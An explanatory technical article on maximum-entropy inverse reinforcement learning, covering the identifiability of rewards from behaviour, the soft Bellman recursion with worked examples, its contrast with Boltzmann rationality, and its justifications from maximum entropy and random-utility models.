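# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning as a model of human demonstrations, and what its optimal policies reveal about the reward

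## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals, expressed as a reward, from its behaviour. A reward is a numerical score for each thing the agent might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In the inverse problem, the observed agent is usually called the "demonstrator" and may be a person, an animal or another program.

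Inferring a reward from someone's actions requires an assumption about how the reward leads to those actions. One widely used assumption is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) described the method built on this assumption as the most popular formulation of the inverse problem at the time. It is odd to attribute a preference for randomness to a person, and the argument for doing so starts with the problems that arise without it.

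A person who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A, and the walk fits both explanations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses this example to show the basic ambiguity in inferring what someone wants from what they do. The difference matters when circumstances change. If the road to B closes but a third place, C, is still open, someone who dislikes A will leave for C, while someone who likes B has no reason to.

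### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, in which time advances in steps. At step $t$ the demonstrator is in a *state* $s_t$ (for the walker, a place on the map) and picks an *action* $a_t$ (a direction, or standing still). The *environment dynamics* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ are the probabilities of each next state $s'$ given the present state $s$ and action $a$. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects those probabilities.

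The *reward* $r_t(s,a)$ is a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. It has a time index because a person's wants can change, though much of the literature drops the index and assumes one fixed reward. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps. If it is infinite, $\gamma$ has to be below 1 to keep the discounted total finite.

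A *policy* $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The subscript $t$ marks it as a *time-varying policy*, whose probabilities may differ between steps. For example, a commuter standing outside the station may buy coffee with twenty minutes to spare but run with two minutes left. When the horizon is infinite and the reward is fixed, the future looks the same from every step, so Gleave and Toyer, like most writers, assume that the policy does not vary over time.

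Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the record of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$. If $\mu_0(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in $s_0$, the trajectory has probability

$$\Pr(\tau) = \mu_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

A perfectly optimal demonstrator follows a policy that maximises the expected discounted total of reward,

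$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r_t(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

An observer sees trajectories, not the policy itself. But as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, if the demonstrator keeps one policy and visits every state over and over, the observer can recover that policy in the long run by counting how often each action follows each state. Theorists can therefore separate the problem of estimating the policy from data from the problem of inferring the reward from the policy. Any ambiguity about the reward that remains when the observer knows the policy exactly does not come from a lack of data.

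### Copying a person and understanding one

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows everything above except the reward, has the demonstrator's policy or a sample of trajectories, and looks for a reward that would produce such behaviour. This requires an assumption about how a reward yields a policy. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption the behavioural model. Perfect optimality is one such model, and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is another.

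In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward from behavior, which are to learn a task from an expert and to learn the reward itself, as when someone tries to elicit a person's preferences.

For copying an expert, any reward will do if a program trained on it behaves like the expert. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward but is guaranteed to find a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by that unknown reward. The guarantee is possible because methods of this kind assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer can measure, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. The expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals,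 so a program that matches the expert on every expected feature total also matches the expert on expected reward, whatever the weights are.

A psychologist who watches a mouse in a maze wants to know what the mouse is after, and a reward that reproduces its route may still be wrong about that. A machine that has to act for someone also needs to know what that person wants. Amin, Jiang and Singh formalise this as a sequence of tasks in which the machine tries to limit how often it surprises a human by acting worse than the human would have. A reward that fits the first task but misstates what the human wants can fail on the next.

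The two uses overlap, because people often want a copy that still works in a new environment. Cao and colleagues connect this to the 1976 critique by the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a model fitted to the old decisions will mispredict the new ones. Predicting what the walker does after the road closes requires knowing the reward, or at least the parts of it relevant to C, so copying in a changed environment belongs with the harder use.

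### When the demonstrator never errs

Control engineers studied the inverse problem before computer scientists did. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who observes an optimal control rule can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Economists had been inferring preferences from purchases since Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on revealed preference, and Cao and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Thomas Sargent that extended the idea to decisions made over time. They credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the machine-learning version is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

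Their condition is short enough to use by hand. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it for an infinite horizon and a reward $R(s)$ that depends only on the state. A policy that picks one action per state is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

The matrix $P_a$ holds the transition probabilities under action $a$, $P_\pi$ holds those under the observed policy, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists, for each state, the discounted total reward the demonstrator collects by following the observed policy from that state. The condition therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as the one any other action would lead to.

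Now apply it to a walker with two places and two actions, "stay" and "cross". The walker crosses from A to B and then stays. From B the total is $V(B) = R(B)/(1-\gamma)$, and from A it is $V(A) = R(A) + \gamma R(B)/(1-\gamma)$. The condition requires $V(B) \ge V(A)$, and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$R(B) \ge R(A).$$

The rewards that fit the walk are exactly those that satisfy this inequality, so the inequality is all an observer can learn about the reward, however long the walker stays in B.

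A reward of zero everywhere can explain the demonstrations, because it makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Amin and Singh note that this remains true however many other environments we watch the demonstrator in. An observer can reject this explanation only by using an assumption from outside the data, such as that people usually want something.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. "Likes B" could be a reward of 0 at A and 1 at B, and "dislikes A" could be −1 at A and 0 at B. These rewards differ by a constant, and Amin and Singh prove that in this setting, adding a constant to every state's reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the optimal policies in any environment. With only two places, then, liking B and disliking A are the same preference. With a third place, C, they are different preferences. The rewards for A, B and C are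 (0, 1, 0) for the person who likes B and (−1, 0, 0) for the person who dislikes A. No constant or rescaling turns one into the other, but the walk from A to B still fits both.

Watching a perfect optimiser also doesn't reveal how much better the best action is than the others, however long the observer watches. If the demonstrator receives the same positive reward for taking the observed action in every state, and nothing for any other action, the observed policy is the only optimal one, whether that reward is a hundredth or a million. Cao and colleagues give a looser version in which the reward may differ from state to state. That version can fail for a far-sighted demonstrator, who might give up a small reward now to reach a state with a large one.

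Amin and Singh describe a grid of squares with walls, in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. The only reward may be at $x$, or there may also be a smaller reward at another square $y$, which the agent passes through whenever some shortest path to $x$ allows. The agent's policy is the same in both cases. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids, they gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest nothing, then tried to recover these rewards from the complete optimal policy in a single maze. Across a hundred random mazes and a range of settings, even the best attempt got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

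Ng and Russell knew that their condition left too many candidates, so they proposed choosing the reward that most separates the observed policy from other policies, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large rewards to favour simple answers. In the two-place walk, this rule maximises $2\,(R(B)-R(A)) - \lambda\,(|R(A)|+|R(B)|)$ within whatever bounds the observer sets on the reward. If $\lambda$ is below 2, the chosen reward makes B as good and A as bad as the bounds permit. If $\lambda$ is above 2, it is zero everywhere. For the same walk, then, the observer's choice of penalty determines whether the rule infers a strong preference or none. The rule may be good enough for copying the walker, but it is hard to defend as a way of inferring what the walker wants.

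### What random choices can add

People do not always take the best action. This is a problem for a model that assumes perfect optimality, since one clear mistake can rule out every interesting reward. But mistakes may also provide information about the reward. Cao and colleagues observe that a perfect optimiser's choices do not vary smoothly with the reward. If the second-best route gradually becomes more attractive, the optimiser keeps taking the best route until the other overtakes it, then switches completely. A demonstrator who sometimes takes the worse route might take it more often as the gap narrows, and an observer could measure that.

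Entropy is the standard measure of how random such choices are. For two actions with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

A coin flip between two routes has entropy $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the highest possible with two actions. A 90–10 split has entropy 0.33, a 99–1 split 0.06, and a walker who always takes the same route has entropy zero.

Suppose the walker makes a single choice between two routes with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and gets a bonus for entropy with weight $\lambda$, the temperature (a different quantity from Ng and Russell's penalty). The best probabilities then satisfy

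$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\lambda}.$$

A 90–10 split means that the first route is better by about 2.2 times the temperature, while a 60–40 split means it is better by only 0.4 times the temperature. A perfect optimiser would take the first route every time in both cases. Zero reward also no longer explains every behaviour, because someone with nothing to gain from either route would do best to split 50–50. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the purpose of such bonuses in the inverse problem is to keep arbitrary constant rewards from rationalising whatever the expert does. Because the model gives every action some probability, an occasional wrong turn no longer rules out an otherwise sensible reward. Gleave and Toyer stress that this matters for humans, who often fall short of the optimum in complex tasks.

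All of this depends on the behavioural model being right. If the walker takes the longer route one day in ten out of habit or inattention, the formula will still convert the 90–10 split into a preference. In a single choice, the frequencies determine the difference in reward if the walker fits the model perfectly. But a walk has many steps, and even for such a walker, the appeal of a step towards B includes whatever the walker expects to gain after arriving, so frequent departures from A could reflect a reward for leaving or a reward that comes much later.

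So we need to know which policies are optimal for some reward under the maximum-entropy model, and whether such a policy reveals which reward it is optimal for. If nearly every policy is optimal for some reward, finding a reward that fits is no evidence that the demonstrator follows the model.

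## From a reward to a policy that changes over time

To learn which policies are optimal for some reward, we first need to know which policy a given reward produces. In the maximum-entropy model, a demonstrator with $T$ steps ahead follows the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Big(r_t(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\, H\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right], \qquad H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

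This is the perfect optimiser's total plus an entropy bonus at every step, weighted by a positive temperature $\lambda$. The discount applies to the bonus as well as the reward, which Gleave and Toyer say is necessary to keep the total finite when the horizon is infinite. Shehab and colleagues omit $\lambda$, which is the same as setting it to 1. Multiplying every reward and the temperature by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so fixing the temperature only sets the unit of reward and loses no generality.

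The demonstrator earns the bonus only for randomness in its own choices, not for uncertainty in their outcomes. Gleave and Toyer give an example of what goes wrong without this restriction. An agent can take a sure route to a goal with reward 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with reward −100. In an earlier version of the method, the probability of a whole trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. If we extend that version to an environment with random outcomes, the agent can in effect get the lucky outcome by giving up $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ of reward, however bad the unlucky one is. An agent that discounts steeply enough would then take the shortcut, even though its expected reward is −49.5.

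### The best way to make one choice

Suppose the demonstrator has a single decision to make and action $a$ is worth $x(a)$. The problem is to choose probabilities $p(a)$ that maximise $\sum_a p(a)x(a) + \lambda H(p)$. The solution is

$$p^*(a) = \frac{e^{x(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b e^{x(b)/\lambda},$$

and the maximum is $\lambda \ln Z$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this by setting a derivative to zero. A slightly different proof also shows how much the demonstrator loses by choosing any other probabilities. Taking logarithms of the formula for $p^*$ gives $x(a) = \lambda\ln p^*(a) + \lambda \ln Z$. If we substitute this for $x(a)$ in the objective, we get

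$$\sum_a p(a)x(a) + \lambda H(p) = \lambda\ln Z - \lambda\, D(p\,\|\,p^*), \qquad D(p\,\|\,p^*) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p^*(a)}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative. To see this, use the fact that $\ln u \le u - 1$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Summing over the actions with $p(a)>0$,

$$-D(p\,\|\,p^*) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p^*(a)}{p(a)} \le \sum_a \big(p^*(a) - p(a)\big) \le 0,$$

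and both inequalities are equalities only if $p = p^*$. So $p^*$ is the best choice and no other is as good.

The quantity $\lambda \ln Z$, or $\lambda$ times the log-sum-exp of $x/\lambda$, is a smooth approximation to the maximum of $x(a)$. It is at least as large as the maximum and exceeds it by at most $\lambda \ln |A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, with equality when all the actions are equally good.

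*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) proves that any bonus for randomness gives a single best mix if it is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. But the exponential form and the guarantee that every action gets some probability are particular to the entropy used here. With a different measure called Tsallis entropy, the best mix can give poor actions zero probability.

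### Working back from the last step

Most decisions also affect what the demonstrator can do next. But at the last step nothing follows, so the one-choice formula applies directly, with $x(a)$ equal to the immediate reward. Once we know what each state is worth at the last step, we can treat the step before it as a single choice too, and so on back to the start. Set $V_T(s) = 0$ for every state, then compute for $t = T-1, T-2, \dots, 0$:

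$$Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V_t(s) = \lambda\ln\sum_b e^{Q_t(s,b)/\lambda}.$$

By the one-choice formula, the best probabilities at that step are

$$\pi_t^*(a\mid s) = e^{(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))/\lambda}.$$

$V_t(s)$ is the *soft value* of a state, the best attainable total of future reward and entropy bonus from there. $Q_t(s,a)$ is the same total if the demonstrator begins with action $a$. When the final state carries a reward of its own, as in the version that Cao and colleagues use, $V_T$ is that reward instead of zero. (Readers who look up the recursion in Shehab and colleagues will find $Q_t$ inside the log-sum that defines $V_{t+1}$. It should be $Q_{t+1}$.)

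The proof is by induction. Suppose $V_{t+1}(s')$ is the best attainable total from each state $s'$ at step $t+1$, and that one policy attains it from all of them. Because the environment is Markov, what is attainable from $s'$ doesn't depend on how the demonstrator got there. The best continuation after action $a$ is therefore worth $\gamma$ times the expected $V_{t+1}$, whatever probabilities the demonstrator uses at step $t$. The remaining problem is a single choice among actions worth $Q_t(s,a)$, which we have already solved.

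Without the recursion, we would have to compare whole trajectories, whose number grows exponentially with the horizon. Shehab and colleagues run experiments on a grid of 25 squares with five actions and 50 steps. There are about $10^{35}$ action sequences from any square, but the recursion needs only 6,250 values of $Q$.

The loss formula for one choice also extends to the whole problem. Take any policy $\pi$ and apply the formula at each state it visits, with $x(a) = Q_t(s_t,a)$. The expected reward and bonus at step $t$ then equal $V_t(s_t)$, minus $\gamma$ times the expected $V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$, minus $\lambda D$. When we add up the steps with their discounts, the soft values cancel in pairs except for the first, and the result is

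$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, D\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*_t(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

If $\pi$ does as well as $\pi^*$, the right-hand side is zero, so (as long as $\gamma$ is above zero) $\pi$ must agree with $\pi^*$ in every state it visits. The two policies therefore agree in every possible starting state, so they reach the same states at the second step, where they must agree again, and so on. Since $\pi^*$ gives every action a positive probability, the states they visit are all the states that any sequence of actions could reach. In an unreachable state, $\pi$ can be anything without affecting how well it does.

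A perfect optimiser can have many optimal policies when two actions are equally good. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the properties of "the" optimal policy are then ambiguous, apart from its expected total reward. For example, two perfect optimisers with the same reward may visit different places. Maximum-entropy demonstrators with the same reward and temperature all take any given action in a given situation with the same probability, so the reward and temperature together determine how likely each behaviour is.

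### Home and Away

A demonstrator is in one of two places, Home or Away, and has two actions. "Stay" always keeps the demonstrator in the same place, and "move" always leads to the other place. There are two steps, no discounting and a temperature of 1. The demonstrator gets a reward of 1 for each step that begins at Home and 0 for each step that begins Away.

At the last step, the demonstrator's choice can't affect its reward, because the reward for being Home comes before the choice and no reward comes after it. Both actions are therefore worth 1 at Home and 0 Away, so the best policy in each place is to choose each action with probability 1/2. The entropy of this choice adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, which makes the soft values 1.693 at Home and 0.693 Away.

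At the first step, the choice determines where the last step begins. From Home, staying is worth $1 + 1.693 = 2.693$ and moving is worth $1 + 0.693 = 1.693$. The difference is 1, so the demonstrator stays with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.731$. From Away, moving is worth $1.693$ and staying is worth $0.693$, so the demonstrator moves with the same probability.

| Step | Place | $Q$ for stay | $Q$ for move | Soft value | Chance of the action that ends at Home |
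|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Home | 1 | 1 | 1.693 | 0.5 |
| Last | Away | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| First | Home | 2.693 | 1.693 | 3.006 | 0.731 |
| First | Away | 0.693 | 1.693 | 2.006 | 0.731 |

The soft value of 3.006 for starting at Home is the sum of 1.731 in expected reward, 0.582 in bonus at the first step and 0.693 in bonus at the last. Always staying at the first step and flipping a coin at the last would give more reward but less bonus, for a total of 2.693. Flipping a coin at both steps would give a total of 2.886.

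### The same reward, different behaviour

The policy in this example changes over time even though the reward stays the same. At the first step the demonstrator favours Home, and at the last step is indifferent, because being Home afterwards would bring nothing. If we add more steps at the beginning, the chance of choosing Home is 0.731 at every step except the last. In a larger map the deadline affects choices earlier. Someone five moves from Home with five steps left can no longer begin a step there, so Home no longer affects the choice. An observer who sees a person's behaviour change therefore can't conclude that the person's wants have changed, since the change may only reflect how little time is left.

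With an infinite horizon there is no last step at which to begin the recursion. Instead, we look for soft values that satisfy

$$V(s) = \lambda\ln\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')}{\lambda}\right)$$

when the same $V$ appears on both sides. If $\gamma$ is below 1, exactly one $V$ does this. Kang's proof starts from the fact that when no action's value changes by more than some amount, the log-sum-exp doesn't change by more than that amount either. The discount then shrinks the change. So if we put two different guesses for $V$ into the right-hand side, the results are closer together than the guesses were, by a factor of at least $1/\gamma$. Repeating the calculation brings every guess to the same answer.

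The same fact explains why the optimal policy stays fixed over time. Suppose the soft values $V_t$ varied from step to step. For every $k$, the largest gap between $V_t$ and the fixed solution $V$ would be at most $\gamma^k$ times the largest gap at step $t+k$. These gaps are bounded because discounted totals of a bounded reward and a bounded bonus are bounded. Since $\gamma^k$ shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, the gap at step $t$ must be zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an infinite horizon, the demonstrator in the example chooses Home with probability 0.711 at every step. If the reward changes over time, this argument fails and the policy can change too, even with an infinite horizon.

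A distant deadline therefore hardly matters to someone who discounts. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and with 50 steps left, the finite-horizon and infinite-horizon soft values differ by at most about half a percent of the largest absolute infinite-horizon soft value.

Gleave and Toyer suggest treating a demonstration that ends early as an infinite trajectory that enters a final state and stays there, so the observer must also infer that state's reward. They warn that software for inverse reinforcement learning often implicitly sets this reward to zero. This can matter a great deal, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy when the number of steps is fixed, but it can when the demonstrator's actions affect how soon the rewards stop. In Hopper, a simulation of a one-legged robot, a constant positive reward until the episode ends and zero afterwards is enough to produce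 seemingly competent behaviour.

### Very low and very high temperatures

In the Home and Away example, the chance of choosing Home at the first step is $1/(1+e^{-1/\lambda})$, where $\lambda$ is the temperature. It is 0.525 at a temperature of 10 and above 0.9999 at a temperature of 0.1.

As the temperature $\lambda$ approaches zero, the log-sum-exp approaches the ordinary maximum and the demonstrator becomes a perfect optimiser. Geist and colleagues bound how much ordinary reward the demonstrator loses by acting randomly at a given temperature. For the entropy bonus with an infinite horizon, the bound is $\lambda\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$. With two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 6.9 at a temperature of 1 and 0.07 at a temperature of 0.01.

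As the temperature $\lambda$ goes to zero, the policy converges to one particular optimal policy, which doesn't always split evenly between equally good actions. Suppose two actions lead to places with the same ordinary value, but the first place has two actions tied for best and the second has only one. At a low temperature, the first place is worth about $\lambda\ln 2$ more, because the demonstrator can choose randomly between the tied actions without losing reward. The action probabilities depend on this difference divided by $\lambda$, which stays near $\ln 2$ however small $\lambda$ is, so in the limit the demonstrator goes to the first place two times out of three. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* notes that policies converge this way in problems small enough to list every state and action, but their behaviour in larger problems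 is poorly understood.

At very high temperatures, the reward has little effect on the demonstrator's choices. If every state offers the same number of actions, the demonstrator chooses almost uniformly among them. Where some states offer more actions than others, the demonstrator favours actions that lead to those states, because of the entropy bonus, whatever the reward there.

### Boltzmann rationality

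Boltzmann rationality, another common model of imperfect choice, uses almost the same formula. Skalse and Abate (2022) define it in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as choosing each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^\star(s,a))$, where $Q^\star$ is the ordinary optimal value, the expected total reward of taking action $a$ and acting perfectly from then on. They call $\beta$ a temperature parameter, but a higher $\beta$ means less randomness, whereas a higher $\lambda$ means more. Ramachandran and Amir used this model in their Bayesian method.

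Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy demonstrators differ in what they expect of their own later choices. Both choose randomly at every step, but a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator evaluates each action as if all its later choices will be optimal. A maximum-entropy demonstrator accounts for its later randomness, including both the reward lost and the entropy bonus gained.

In the Home and Away example, the two models give identical policies. In either place, the demonstrator chooses between two actions with equal probability at the last step, so the randomness of that choice adds 0.693 to both soft values and cancels out of the first choice. To tell the models apart, we need places where the later choices differ.

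Suppose a diner picks one of two cafés and then a dish, again with a temperature of 1 and no discounting. The first café has one dish worth 1.2 and one worth 0, while the second has two dishes worth 1 each. Choosing a café brings no reward itself. If the diner were sure to order the best dish, the first café would be worth 1.2 and the second 1, so a Boltzmann-rational diner goes to the first with probability 0.55.

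A maximum-entropy diner who goes to the first café orders the worthless dish 23% of the time. The expected reward there is 0.92 and the bonus is 0.54, which gives a soft value of 1.46. In the second café both dishes give a reward of 1, so the diner orders each with equal probability and gets the full bonus of 0.69, for a soft value of 1.69. The diner therefore goes to the second café with probability 0.56.

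The most likely café is therefore not the one a perfect optimiser would choose. Skalse and Abate group together the models in which every action has some probability and the most probable actions are always the ones optimal for the reward. Boltzmann rationality belongs to this group at every temperature, but maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does not. An observer who mistook the maximum-entropy diner for a Boltzmann-rational one, and saw only the choice of café, would conclude that the best dish was at the second café.

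## Arguments for modelling people this way

The maximum-entropy diner prefers the second café because it has two good dishes to choose between at random, which few people would give as a reason for liking a café. But researchers have derived the same choice rule from several starting points, most of which don't assume a taste for randomness. One derivation concerns prediction from limited information, another concerns people whose tastes vary in ways an observer can't see, and a recent one starts from axioms.

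### Predicting behaviour from averages

Suppose an observer knows only some averages of the demonstrator's behaviour, such as the number of steps spent at Home. Let the vector $\phi(s,a)$ list the measured features of each state and action, and let $F$ be the demonstrator's expected discounted total of those features. As in Abbeel and Ng's method, any policy that matches $F$ earns as much reward as the demonstrator, but many policies match $F$.

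*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies Edwin Jaynes's 1957 principle that, of all the probability distributions that fit what we know, we should use the one with the highest entropy. Any other distribution would favour some behaviours over others without support from the data. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) applies the principle to the demonstrator's choices at each step, which means finding the policy with the highest expected total entropy among those that match $F$.

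Gleave and Toyer solve it with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that turn a constraint into a penalty. With one multiplier in the vector $\theta$ for each feature, the quantity to maximise over policies is

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t H\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right] + \theta^\top\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\right] - F\right).$$

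For a fixed $\theta$, $\theta^\top F$ is constant. The rest is the maximum-entropy objective with reward $r(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$ and a temperature of 1, so the soft recursion solves it. The multipliers therefore serve as reward weights, although nobody assumed that the demonstrator had a reward.

We can also check the answer without calculus. Suppose $\pi_\theta$ is optimal for the weights $\theta$ and matches the averages. Any other policy that matches them has the same expected reward, $\theta^\top F$. Since $\pi_\theta$ maximizes expected reward plus entropy, no such policy can have higher entropy.

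To find the weights, the observer starts with a guess, computes the optimal policy, and raises the weight of each feature that the policy collects less of than the demonstrator did. Gleave and Toyer show that, when the reward is linear in the features, each adjustment also moves the weights in the direction that makes the demonstrations more likely under the model, with later actions discounted. Fitting by likelihood still works when the reward is a neural network, but the feature-matching argument no longer applies.

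In the two-step Home and Away example, suppose the demonstrator starts at Home and spends 1.8 steps there on average. The first step always begins at Home, so the second must begin there 80% of the time. The observer therefore infers that the demonstrator stays with probability 0.8 at the first step, which corresponds to a reward of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ for each step at Home. The average contains no information about the last choice, so the observer predicts 50–50. (If the average were 2, no finite reward would match it. Ziebart and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that every action has some probability.)

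Predicting 50–50 at the last step limits how badly the observer can do, even though the demonstrator may in fact always stay. A forecast's score at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action taken, so lower is better. The forecast above has an expected total score of 1.19 against every demonstrator who averages 1.8 steps at Home. Any other forecast does worse against the one who actually chooses 80–20 and then 50–50. Ziebart and colleagues prove this guarantee in general, including for environments with random outcomes.

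This argument supports the model as a way of forecasting behaviour when the observer has only averages. An observer who has watched the demonstrator stay at the last step fifty times has no reason to keep predicting 50–50. The argument is not about how people choose, and it gives much weaker support for reading $\theta$ as what the person wants. Gleave and Toyer write that the resemblance between the soft recursion and the ordinary one makes us "(somewhat) justified" in treating the multipliers as reward weights.

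The argument is stronger when the aim is to imitate the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues simulated five imperfect attempts to hover a helicopter. A method that assumed the demonstrations were optimal performed poorly, because no cost function had an optimal flight whose features matched those of the demonstrations. The maximum-entropy method also inferred a cost function, and a controller optimised for it flew at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost.

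### Why only the demonstrator's own choices count

Gleave and Toyer's shortcut example is based on the 2008 method, which weights each trajectory by $e^{\text{total reward}}$. These weights agree with the soft recursion when actions have deterministic outcomes and there is no discounting. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each weight by the probabilities of the outcomes. They described this as an approximation that assumes randomness in the environment has little effect on behaviour.

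The assumption can fail badly. Suppose a lottery ticket gives a reward of 10 with probability 1% and −1 otherwise, while not buying it gives 0. Buying has an expected reward of −0.89, so at a temperature of 1 the soft recursion predicts that the person buys the ticket 29% of the time. Under the trajectory formula, the weights are 1 for not buying, $0.99e^{-1}\approx 0.36$ for buying and losing, and $0.01e^{10}\approx 220$ for buying and winning. The formula therefore predicts that the person buys the ticket and wins more than 99% of the time, though this can happen at most 1% of the time. It treats winning as something the person can choose, with a penalty of $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ subtracted from the reward.

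The mistake also distorts the inferred reward. If an observer knows that losing has a reward of −1 and fits the trajectory formula to a person who buys the ticket 29% of the time, the observer will infer that the prize is worth about 1.5 instead of 10.

A different problem arises if we keep the true probabilities of the outcomes and look for the policy with the highest trajectory entropy. Without discounting, and with a known starting state, Gleave and Toyer's decomposition is

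$$H(\text{trajectory}) = \sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) + \sum_t H(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The first sum measures the unpredictability of the environment. Including it in the bonus rewards the demonstrator for gambling, since an action with two equally likely outcomes earns an extra $\ln 2$ at a temperature of 1. The second sum is the *causal entropy*, which measures only the randomness of the demonstrator's own choices.

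It also matters that the randomness of each choice is measured given only the states up to that point. In Home and Away, knowing where every step begins reveals every choice except the last. If we measured the randomness of the actions given that whole sequence of states, only the last choice would count, however randomly the demonstrator had made the others.

### People with private tastes

Economists usually start by assuming that people maximise exactly. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this assumption needs a supplement because an exact maximiser always makes the same choice in the same state, while real people in the same observed state make different choices. Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of single choices attributes these differences to things the observer can't see. John Rust extended the model in 1987 to sequences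 of choices, such as when to replace a bus engine.

In each state, every action $a$ has a private shock $\varepsilon(a)$ that adds to its reward. The person sees the current shocks and takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) describes the shocks as components of utility that the agent observes and the analyst does not. For example, a commuter may want to pass the bakery on a given morning, and the analyst does not observe this.

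The softmax rule follows if the shocks have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. With mean zero and spread $\lambda$, the probability that a shock is at most $x$ is

$$G(x) = \exp\left(-e^{-x/\lambda - c}\right),$$

where $c \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. If the shocks are independent, the probability that the best action's total is at most $x$ is the product of the probabilities for each action:

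$$\prod_a G\big(x - Q(s,a)\big) = \exp\left(-e^{-x/\lambda-c}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}\right) = G\big(x - V(s)\big),\qquad V(s) = \lambda\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

The best total is therefore another Gumbel variable. Its mean, $V(s)$, is the soft value with temperature $\lambda$.

The choice probabilities follow from how $V(s)$ responds to a small change in one action's value. If $Q(s,a)$ rises slightly, the best total rises by the same amount when the person chooses $a$, and otherwise stays the same. The probability of choosing $a$ is therefore the derivative of $V(s)$ with respect to $Q(s,a)$, which is $e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda}$.

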